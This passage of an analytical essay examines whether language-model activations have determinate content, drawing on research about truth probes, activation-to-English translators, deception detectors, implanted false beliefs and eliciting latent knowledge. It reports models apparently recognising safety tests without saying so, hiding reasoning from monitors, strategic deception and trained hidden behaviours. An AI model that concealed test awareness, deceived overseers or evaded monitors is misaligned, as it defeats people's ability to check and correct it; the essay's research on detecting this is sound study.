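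Huh and colleagues found that alignment increases as models improve, but their best scores for pictures and text were only about 0.16 out of 1 on a related measure. Some of the increase may also be an artefact. Landau and Keren report that Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the earlier effects disappeared, leaving a more modest agreement about local structure. They called this an "Aristotelian" view, in contrast to the Platonic one.

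The evidence for convergence is better within a narrow domain. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

A more striking result comes from *vec2vec*, a method that Rishi Jha and colleagues published in 2025. It translates between embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single vector for purposes such as search. Translation methods normally learn from pairs of vectors that the two models produce for the same text, but vec2vec learns without such pairs. It learns to map each model's vectors into a shared space and out again, so that translated vectors are hard to distinguish from the second model's real ones, a round trip returns the original vector, and texts that were close together stay close. For the best pairs of models,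 the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means they point in the same direction. In some cases, vec2vec matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to their counterparts without a mistake.

If the embeddings had been as symmetrical as the compass, vec2vec should often have settled on a wrong pairing that preserved the structure equally well. Its success suggests that the vectors are arranged irregularly enough for one pairing to fit much better than the rest, as with the ring of roads of different lengths. The map also can't have created the match itself, as an unrestricted alignment map can, because it was trained without the correct pairings. So internal structure can almost uniquely determine which state of one model corresponds to which state of another.

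But a match between two models doesn't connect either of them to the world. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled tokens, in which "C5" might stand for another square. The network's directions for the two games looked unrelated at first, with an average similarity of 0.03. After a suitable rotation at each layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The researchers used only one network and found the rotation from known pairs, so this isn't evidence that separate models converge. The board's structure was the same under both sets of tokens, so it could not determine which square "C5" named.

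Two models can also represent something that doesn't exist in similar ways. If developers trained two models on the Sherlock Holmes stories, both might well arrange the characters in the same way, but this would not settle facts the stories leave open, such as Holmes's blood type. More generally, models that learn from overlapping text should share its structure, including its mistakes. Landau and Keren conclude that alignment shows at most that models organise information in similar ways, and that it can't solve Fodor's disjunction problem, because two models may share a state that responds to both flies and bees.

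Matching a model directly with the world might give us good reason to pair each state with a particular city. The world's cities form an irregular pattern, so a model's internal map of them might fit the globe in only one way, and distance is a natural relation, unlike Newman's relation on the teaspoons. But an atlas fits the globe in the same way, so we would still need something like Williams's test to decide whether the states represent the cities or what people have written about them.

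The same is true of the truth direction. If vec2vec or a similar method mapped one model's truth direction onto another's, this would be good evidence that the two directions represent the same thing. But they would also match if both represented what is widely believed, because the models have read many of the same texts and people with many of the same beliefs have rated their answers. A match with a model that had learned from measurements instead of text would be better evidence that the direction represents truth, because that model would be less likely to share people's mistakes.

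## Does content depend on an interpreter, or on consciousness?

The theories so far start with a single state, such as the toad's F or the truth direction, and try to explain what gives it content. *Interpretationism* starts with the whole system and holds that the system has whatever beliefs and desires the best interpretation attributes to it. The best-known versions come from the philosophers Lewis, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, who disagreed about which evidence an interpreter may use and what makes one interpretation better than another.

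### Davidson, Dennett and Lewis

Davidson's interpreter, like Quine's linguist, has only behaviour to go on. She notes which sentences people accept as true, and when. But whether someone accepts a sentence depends both on what it means and on what they believe, so she has to work out both from the same evidence. In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and your companion admires the "yawl". (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place.) He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. Under Davidson's *principle of charity*, the interpreter should prefer a reading on which people are mostly consistent and mostly right, by her own standards. If your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably just uses the word differently.

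Dennett described a strategy for prediction, the *intentional stance*. To predict a chess program's next move, you can assume that it wants to win and knows the position, then work out what it ought to do. You don't need to know how the program works. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them.

*Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) shows that Lewis relied on more than behaviour, although people often read him as relying on behaviour alone. Lewis imagined working out what a man called Karl believes and wants from all the physical facts, including Karl's brain, surroundings, evolutionary ancestry and what he would have done in other circumstances. The only restriction is that nobody may describe these facts in mental or semantic terms. Lewis could therefore distinguish the two rabbit-watching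 networks with identical outputs, because one of them keeps a record of each animal.

For Lewis, the right interpretation is the one that best fits *folk psychology*, the principles people tacitly use to make sense of one another. According to these principles, people mostly do what their beliefs and desires give them reason to do, and mostly believe what their senses support. Elliott stresses that Lewis required people to be only roughly rational, so the objection that nobody reasons like an ideal statistician does not apply to his view.

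Such principles are necessary because choices alone cannot separate beliefs from desires. Suppose Karl thinks the chance of rain is 50%, and that an option is worth *r* to him if it rains and *d* if it doesn't. On a rival interpretation, Karl thinks the chance of rain is only 25% but cares three times as much about everything that happens in the rain. The expected value of the option is then

$$0.25 \times 3r + 0.75 \times d = 1.5 \times (0.5r + 0.5d)$$

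The rival interpretation multiplies the value of every option by 1.5, so it ranks the options in the same order and predicts the same choices. But if Karl has just heard a reliable forecast of a 50% chance, his belief fits his evidence only under the original interpretation.

### What ties leave open

If two interpretations satisfy every principle equally well, an interpretationist says there is no fact about which is right, although whatever the best interpretations agree on is settled. Dennett accepted this in 1991. He imagined two observers who attribute different beliefs to the same person and both predict that person's behaviour well, though they go wrong on different occasions. He denied that any deeper fact would show which observer was right. According to Elliott, Lewis also expected indeterminacy in unusual cases, because folk psychology is a tool for everyday use and offers little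 help with the puzzles philosophers invent.

Some differences between interpretations are harmless. Lewis compared the contents of mental states to the numbers we assign to temperatures. We can call the same temperature 20 °C or 68 °F because both scales put temperatures in the same order. Similarly, we use contents to keep track of a state's causes and effects, and more than one way of assigning contents can do this well.

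Interpretationism offers a good way to distinguish representing what is true from representing what people commonly believe. These are different contents, whereas Celsius and Fahrenheit are two ways of stating the same temperature. Someone who believes that goldfish forget everything within seconds should expect a goldfish to fail a memory test, while someone who believes only that most people say so should expect a survey to confirm that most people do, and might bet on the goldfish passing. We can find the difference by asking what the system would do, given what it wants. We would miss it if our theory considered only what causes a state.

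However, this tells us what the whole system believes, not what its parts represent. Lewis assigned content to a person's whole set of beliefs and desires, and left open whether that set divides into smaller states that each have content. A model might bet as though it believed that goldfish are forgetful, even if the truth direction carried information only about what people say and other parts of the model did the remaining computation that produced the bets.

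### Interpreting a language model

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) revives Lewis's project and applies it to machines. Researchers often report which concepts are active in a model, but "kill" and "humans" are both active whether it represents *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Identifying the whole proposition is not enough either, since the model might believe it, want it to be true, or merely suppose it. Chalmers therefore proposes *thought logging*, in which a second system would record entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess" and "Judge (credence 0.8): If I move Qf8, I will win". Lewis admitted that nobody could get the physical facts needed to interpret Karl. Researchers can get nearly all the computational facts about a network, though Chalmers thinks they may also need facts about its surroundings.

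Interpretation can leave a model's beliefs partly unsettled, as in a case Chalmers describes. Meng and colleagues altered a language model so that it continued "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". The travel advice supports interpreting the model as believing that the tower was in Rome, and the failure to name the tower counts against it. There may be no fact about whether the model has a belief with a gap in it or just a collection of verbal habits.

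Many people doubt that a language model believes anything. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers sets this question aside by speaking of *quasi-beliefs*, which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that philosophers must eventually say whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. That may be true, but the answer wouldn't settle what quasi-beliefs are about, because a quasi-belief about goldfish has the same rival contents as a belief about goldfish.

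Lederman and Mahowald ask how a model can coin a new name for something. If a user describes an unnamed stray cat and the model starts calling it "Biscuit", the name can't get this reference from the training text, because nobody had used it for that cat. They point out that an interpretationist has a simple explanation: the model intends to refer to the cat, and has this intention because attributing it explains the model's behaviour well. This explanation does not require the model to be conscious. The case is suggestive but not decisive, because one could also say that the user fixes the reference by accepting the name. Cappelen and Dever now defend a stronger realism, on which language models literally have beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, such as the fact that models answer questions, and argue that answering involves knowing and knowing involves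 believing. Critics can reply that "answer" may not mean quite the same thing when applied to a machine.

A common objection is that a model's answers depend too much on the prompt for it to believe anything. Chalmers replies that models answer many questions consistently, which suggests they have beliefs on those questions, including false beliefs where the answers are wrong. Where the answers vary, the model may be making different judgments at different times. This is reasonable up to a point, since people also change their minds when a question is put differently. But an interpreter who treats every change of answer as a new judgment can fit any behaviour and predict none of it. A good interpretation must say in advance which changes to the prompt should affect the answer, such as new evidence, and which shouldn't, such as a different font or an extra comma.

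### Which system has the beliefs?

Much of the variation disappears if we stop looking for one set of beliefs per model. Chalmers considers four things we might be talking to: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of the model, and a thread that ties one conversation together. He favours the thread. Which of these we are talking to affects which beliefs an interpreter should attribute, though Congdon thinks the question is fruitless.

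Hardware seems a poor choice of what to interpret, because a machine may process many people's conversations at once, and the next reply in any of them may come from a different machine. The weights are more stable, but the same weights can produce an astronomy teacher in one conversation and a flat-earther in another. An interpreter who pooled all these conversations would find constant contradictions. Within a single conversation, the answers are usually much more consistent, and what the model has written so far helps shape what it writes next.

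Even the thread can be too large a unit. If a user asks for a debate between the astronomer and the flat-earther, the model writes both parts, so their claims can't all be its beliefs. We might attribute beliefs to each character, as we do with Sherlock Holmes, but then questions the text leaves open may have no answer. Or we might look for an author behind the characters, who knows that the Earth is round and writes the flat-earther's lines anyway. The truth direction could be evidence for such an author. If the activation for "the Earth is flat" stayed at the false end while the flat-earther asserted it, the best interpretation of the system would differ from the best interpretation of the character. If the activation moved to the true end, we would have less reason to believe in a separate author. Since Poulis and colleagues found that the direction changes with the instructions, a researcher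 would first have to check that the probe still worked in role-play.

### Translating activations into English

Researchers have begun to build something like Quine's translation manuals. One method, *LatentQA*, trains a language model on activations paired with questions and answers about them. Somebody must already know the right answers for the activations used in training.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid that requirement. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. A *verbalizer*, *V*, receives an activation *h* and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A *reconstructor*, *R*, sees only these paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average error

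$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80% of the variation among activations. Anthropic's post *Natural language autoencoders* explains that reconstruction serves as the standard because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check an explanation directly.

But accurate reconstruction does not make a translation correct. Let σ be a code that replaces each word with another in a way that can be reversed. If the verbalizer applied the code to everything it wrote and the reconstructor undid it, the result would be

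$$R(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(V(h)))) = R(V(h))$$

The error is the same, although "rabbit" might now appear wherever "cherry" did. This is Putnam's permutation argument applied to a working tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while reconstruction kept improving.

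The tool writes sensible English mainly because the two copies learned from another model's summaries of text passages before learning to reconstruct activations. The instructions asked that model, Claude Opus 4.5, to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. The translator therefore begins with another model's guess about what goes on in a language model, somewhat as Quine's linguist begins with her own habit of dividing the world into rabbits and owls.

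Several checks narrow the possibilities. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling them or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two copies were probably not passing much hidden information through the exact wording. Translation would not rule out a consistent swap of meanings, however. Researchers can also compare an explanation with the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, the explanation got the topic right but named a source that the passage never mentioned. False details like this are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it recurs over several tokens. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

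Editing an explanation gives a more direct test. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's explanation for the line break between them mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, reconstructed an activation from both the original and the edited version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. In about half the attempts, the model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house".

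That edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment makes that less plausible. A user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers more often, although the edit contained no instruction to do so. This is fairly good evidence that the text had captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to appear in the public version of the service.

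### When two translations are both fluent

Fluency is very weak evidence that an explanation is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing thousands of locations at once. *Dead Salmons* recommends testing an explanation against explicit rivals. One could start testing a translator by giving it activations from a network with random weights. If its explanations sounded just as insightful, we would have little reason to trust an explanation because it sounds insightful.

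Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool, which translates activations into text, to find cases in which Opus 4.6 seemed to think it was being tested but didn't say so. In one safety test, the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its output never mentioned a possible test, but the translation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A critic could translate the same activation as "this reads like the sort of text people write for tests". Both readings are sensible, but the second is a claim about genre, which a model could represent without believing anything about its own situation.

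The researchers say they can't check their reading against the model's true belief because nobody can observe it. Instead, they varied how likely the model should be to think it was being tested, and found that their measure rose and fell as expected. It tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests. On 10 of 16 sets of tests, it detected awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those sets the model never mentioned being tested. But the rewriting also makes a prompt look less like test material, so that drop fits the genre reading too. The two false alarms among 50 ordinary coding transcripts also fit it, since both came from conversations about designing tests.

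To show that one translation is wrong, researchers need cases where the two lead to different predictions. A conversation about writing tests has the right subject matter, but the model is not being tested. A real emergency might read like a badly written test. The model's later behaviour can also help separate the two translations, because a model that represents its actions as having no real consequences may take risks it would otherwise avoid, whereas recognising a genre gives it no reason to do so. Researchers can also compare tools on problems with a known intermediate step. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for instance, a model may first compute "Texas". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a new tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers finds such steps more reliably than two earlier versions.

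If two translations still agreed on all of this, Davidson and Dennett would say that no further fact made one of them correct. Lewis might also look at how the model computes the state. None of the three needs to accept that the model has a true belief hidden from every possible test.

Anthropic already relies on such translations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, partly because newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. The post says that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable and that such tools now form the basis of monitors in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That assessment seems right, because the method often gets the theme correct but invents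 the details.

### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan holds that much of the content researchers attribute to the parts of a system depends on what they want to explain. On her view, often called *content pragmatism*, the core of a computational theory is its account of which mathematical function a mechanism computes. In David Marr's theory of vision, for example, certain cells smooth the image and mark where its brightness changes most sharply. Egan points out that the same mechanism could do the same mathematics inside a creature's ear, where it would have nothing to do with the edges of objects. A scientist who says that the cells represent edges is adding a gloss that explains how the mathematics helps an animal see.

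Mathematically, the truth direction defines a weighted sum of activations. A developer investigating a chatbot's factual errors may find it useful to say that this sum represents truth. Someone studying why raters like the chatbot may prefer to say that it represents approval. A pragmatist can accept both glosses because each serves its purpose. An interpretationist could accept both only if they fitted the whole system equally well, regardless of what anyone wanted to explain.

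The facts still limit which glosses are acceptable. The direction's reading on the unsafe code that every rater approved doesn't depend on what anyone calls the direction. Content pragmatism denies that there is a further fact about whether a high reading would be an *error*. We may be able to accept this for parts of networks. It is harder to accept for people, because explainers have purposes, and a purpose is itself a state with content. If that content also depended on somebody's purposes, every explainer would need another explainer. Egan's view therefore works better as an account of the parts of a system than as a theory of all content.

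### Can experience fix content?

Some philosophers think that consciousness stops this regress. In 1987, Searle replied to Quine that he knows from his own case that he means rabbits and not rabbit parts, even if his behaviour is consistent with both. Later defenders of *phenomenal intentionality*, including Terence Horgan and Angela Mendelovici, argue that the most basic kind of content comes from conscious experience. On this view, what it is like to see a red ball makes the experience about something red and round, regardless of its causes or history. Other states get any content they have from their connection with experiences.

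The argument for this view is partly by elimination. Causes, training and structure all seem to leave several contents possible, but our thoughts seem to have determinate content, so something else must settle it. Kripke considered whether meaning *plus* might be a special experience, such as a distinctive headache that accompanies every thought of the plus sign. He answered that having a headache wouldn't settle whether you should answer 125 or 5 when asked for 68 + 57. Defenders reply that a conscious thought is not like a headache, because its content is part of what it is like to think it. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how an experience could determine the right answers to sums that nobody will ever consider.

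Unconscious beliefs are also a problem for the theory that content depends on consciousness. You still believe that Paris is the capital of France while you are asleep. If that belief gets its content from the conscious thoughts it would produce, the theory relies on dispositions again and must explain which of those thoughts would be mistakes.

If the view is correct and neural networks have no experiences, then no direction in a network represents anything in the basic sense. Researchers could still describe a direction as though it represented truth, much as Egan allows, but nothing in the network would make "truth" rather than "approval" the right description. If some networks do have experiences, there might be a fact about what they think, but researchers would have trouble finding it. Chalmers expects a log of a system's conscious states to be harder to build than a log of its beliefs,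 because it would require a theory of which physical or computational processes give rise to experience. Even with such a theory, researchers would still have to show that the experience was connected to the truth direction.

Chalmers also allows for representations and goals that don't require a mind. A thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and aim for 70 without experiencing warmth. But a theory based on experience doesn't determine whether the thermostat's state is about the air in the room or only about the bending of its own metal strip, and the same kind of question arises for the toad.

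## Can we say what a model believes?

A chatbot might tell a user that goldfish forget everything within seconds. It has made a mistake if it picked up the myth from its training text, but it has lied if it believes that goldfish have good memories. The sentence is false in both cases, and only the chatbot's belief differs. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make the same point about a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report that a player is offside and the referee repeats this, the call is false but honest.

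A lie detector for language models would be valuable, because people often can't check what a model tells them. But to test one, researchers need examples they already know are lies, which requires knowing what the model believed.

### Labelling a lie

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to evaluate such a detector. They are mainly interested in strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum, so it isn't a clear example of strategic deception.

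Role-play makes it harder to label a model's false statements as lies. In one test, a model is told that it is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, that there has been a breach, and that the president is asking whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to write prompts like those in this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It's unclear whether Gemini was lying, because it may have been playing a part, like an actor who says something false on stage.

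A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and had great difficulty convincing it otherwise. After the secret-agent prompts, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always restored its usual identity. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, its false answers were honest. Gemini might instead have been obeying the prompt. But telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which is some evidence against that explanation.

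We usually work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we can guess that it wants food or safety. With a chatbot, we are unsure about both its beliefs and its goals, and all it does is produce words. Having only words to go on is less of a problem with models that run commands and edit files, since their actions can contradict what they say.

Smith and colleagues add that there may be no "ground truth" about which of several similar beliefs a system has. Someone who says he left his keycard at home might believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, and there may be no fact about which. They are probably right, but this kind of indeterminacy is harmless for lie detection. If he tells a colleague that the keycard was stolen on the train, he is lying whichever of these he believes. Indeterminacy causes trouble only when the system would take its own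 statement to be false under some of the candidate beliefs but not others. The unsafe code that every rater approved is such a case. If a model calls the code safe, a high reading on the truth direction suggests an honest mistake only if the direction represents truth and not approval.

Written reasoning can sometimes settle whether a model is being deceptive, as when the model writes down a plan to mislead the user. However, if researchers label only these cases as deceptive, they will count all unwritten deception as honest, and may end up with a detector that only notices written plans. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests four detectors on two kinds of liar. The first kind were models that had been told or pressed to lie. On these, all four detectors did better on more capable models, across 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. The second kind were 13 models trained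 to hold hidden beliefs, which the researchers had verified in the models' written reasoning. On these, the detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Part of its success came from the test's design, since the researchers had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. Written reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

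In a more encouraging result, *Telling FIBS* (2026) found that most probes detected sabotage with an AUROC above 0.90 on the largest models it tested. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. But sabotage is something a model does, so researchers can largely label it without first settling what the model believes.

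### Four criteria for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a state is enough like a belief to be worth calling one. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | A rival to truth that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | True and easy to check online |
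| Coherence | Readings roughly obey logic and survive rewording | True in some imaginary world |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works for every subject | Asserted in reliable texts |
| Use | The model relies on the state as one relies on a belief | Likely to win approval, if the model aims to please |

Researchers can test accuracy only on questions with settled answers, where truth and accepted opinion usually coincide. They can test coherence even when the answer is unknown. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd, and a model's readings should reflect that.

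Uniformity is partly for researchers' convenience. A model could keep track of truth differently for each subject, but then researchers couldn't use a method tested on cities to find out what the model believed about medicine.

At least in principle, the best way to tell whether a model's internal state tracks truth or approval is to test how the model uses it. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella when it rains. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas keep people dry" toward falsehood and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was relying on that state. But a helpful model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but use them differently, so researchers need some idea of the model's goals before they can say what using a belief would look like. Tasks where success depends only on the facts, such as getting a program to run, would help.

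### What truth directions follow

The first probes for truth did not track truth in general. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained classifiers on statements such as "Penguins can fly", none of which contained "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements to a set of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

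In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Poulis and colleagues suspected that the problem lay more in the models than in the probes. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Between layers 4 and 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. We would expect this if the early layers register that a city and a country go together but haven't yet processed "not". In the middle layers, the probes handled negation well, so we can rule out *the city and the country go together* as the content there.

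Poulis and colleagues also trained a probe on one-step arithmetic, such as "37 + 15 = 52". At layer 25, it separated true statements about cities from false ones with an average AUROC of 0.96, so the direction isn't specific to geography. But the numbers were all below 100, and many such equations appear in the training text, so the direction could still represent *texts assert this*. Longer calculations, which texts seldom contain, would be a better test, but the probes did badly on them. A probe trained on two-step problems scored below 0.65 on three-step ones, and performance dropped similarly when statements required counting cities in a list. The model may not have worked out the answer by the end of the statement, so these failures don't show that the direction represents what texts assert.

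Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on a wider range of statements, mainly in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They used five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical conduct. Probes trained on any one of them worked well on the others. That is impressive, but it is awkward for the view that the direction represents truth about the real world. One of the fictional truths was "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", and the ethical examples were descriptions of good or bad behaviour, such as giving a jury the correct information. A direction that separates all of these looks more like *a decent, well-informed person would endorse this*. (People do also say that it's true that Frodo carried the ring, so the fictional cases alone would not be a strong argument.)

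The same probes failed on two kinds of lying. To collect flattering lies, Ying and colleagues asked a model science questions, then asked them again after adding that the user favoured a particular answer and had, for example, a PhD in mathematics. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. For the other kind, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's expectations and counted as a lie. The probes scored around 0.55 on both kinds. On the second kind, a probe that followed truth should have scored near 0 and one that followed the user's expectations near 1, so the result fits neither well.

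The failure on flattery may be partly due to incorrect labels. A mathematician's opinion is evidence about mathematics, so a model that defers to it may have revised its belief. Its new answer would then be honest, even if it was labeled dishonest. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, but it learned from the same labels, so its success doesn't show that they are correct.

Ying and colleagues then tested whether a smaller Llama model used these directions by steering it with them on 1,024 factual questions. Steering with most of the directions specific to one kind of statement slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while steering with the general direction slightly weakened it. The effects were small, but they suggest that no single direction meets both the uniformity and the use criteria. The general direction works across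 subjects but doesn't guide the model's answers, so it may be useful for monitoring a model without being what the model uses to represent its beliefs.

Two other results bear on common belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that the direction separating what people in a past era believed from what they thought false is almost at right angles to the truth direction. The truth direction is therefore unlikely to represent *somebody once believed this*, but it could still represent *informed people believe this now*. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers, froze it, and tracked its readings after the user replied. In one Qwen model, the readings moved with the answer the model kept. We would expect this if the probe tracked a belief that can change, but also if it tracked which answer the model was going to defend.

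None of these tests clearly separates truth from what informed people accept today, because the researchers took most of their labels from what those people accept. A calculator can supply the labels for arithmetic, but the probes have the most trouble with arithmetic once the problems get longer.

### Implanting a false belief

Researchers could avoid some of these problems if they could give a model a belief and then look for it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), and another was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared stating the fact in the prompt, editing the weights directly, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web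 pages.

They measured what they call *belief depth* in three ways. To test *generality*, they gave the model tasks that depended on the fact indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test *robustness*, they told the model that it had been trained on something false, or had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Lastly, they checked whether truth probes classified the fact as true.

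Direct editing did poorly throughout. Prompting produced beliefs that the model applied generally but often dropped when challenged. Fine-tuning on documents worked best, and the beliefs usually survived a debate, although the most absurd ones were fragile. After both fine-tuning and prompting, the probes usually classified the implanted fact as true and the real one as false. A truth probe can therefore give a high reading for a belief that the model readily gives up.

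Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, testing each probe on a topic it had not been trained on. The probes flagged most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended. A probe could flag a falsehood even if the model believed it. One probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

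How deeply a belief is held doesn't settle whether its content is determinate. If you think a shop closes at six but drop the idea as soon as a neighbour says seven, your belief is shallow but has definite content. A model that designs ovens to bake cakes at 450°F and defends that temperature in a debate has a deep belief, but its behaviour fits both *cakes bake best at 450°F* and *the authorities recommend 450°F*. To distinguish these, one would have to show the model many cakes burnt at 450°F and see whether it changed the temperature or kept to the official recommendation.

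Depth does help with the separate question of whether the model has the belief at all. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. There may be no fact about whether the model believed the law, as with the model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The more consistently a model acts on a claim across tasks, the less room there is for this indeterminacy. Robustness is less relevant because it mostly measures how firmly a model keeps to a claim when challenged.

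Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any fact that appears inside a special tag in its prompt. They measured how often the model, without mentioning the tag, acted on a false fact it had never seen in training. It did so 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. They use "believes" to mean "behaves as if it believes".

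Sutradhar and Roger also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" among those the middle layers favored as output. These words appeared often when the original model dealt with a false fact, but the trained model treated false facts in the tag much like true ones. This is good evidence that it wasn't internally marking the fact as false. It could still have represented the fact as something stated in the tag and learned not to mention this. When they rewarded the model for not citing the tag, it cited the tag less, but they warn that training against their own measure makes it harder to trust.

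### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a related problem that arises when a model has information that the people questioning it lack. Suppose a model predicts what a security camera will show, and a thief steals a diamond after putting a photograph of it in front of the lens. The model has inferred that the diamond is gone, but the picture looks fine. Developers want to train a *reporter*, which answers questions using the model's internal state, but they can train it only on cases where people can check the answers.

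Two very different reporters would do perfectly on those cases. A *direct translator* reports what the model takes to be true, while a *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the evidence available to them. For a question about *Y*, their answers are

$$\text{translator: } \arg\max_y P_M(Y=y \mid o_M) \qquad \text{simulator: } \arg\max_y P_H(Y=y \mid o_H)$$

Here *P<sub>M</sub>* and *P<sub>H</sub>* are the probabilities the model and the human assign, and *o<sub>M</sub>* and *o<sub>H</sub>* are what each observes. The translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is still there.

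Friedl and colleagues prove that perfect feedback during training doesn't solve the problem. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any of the models that do best on the training cases may produce the simulator. If the evaluator does make mistakes during training, and they follow a pattern that a model can learn, every fully capable model will be a simulator.

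Real training methods favor some reporters over others, so the first result doesn't show that they will produce simulators. But it has proved hard to make them favor the right ones. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers depend closely on the model's internal state, which a human simulator might ignore. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a reporter that uses the internal state as a random number to choose among the stories that fit what a person saw. Its answers depend on the state but don't report what the state represents. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good its oversight is, then asking it to answer as though the oversight were ideal. This might help, but the model has to extrapolate to oversight that nobody can supply.

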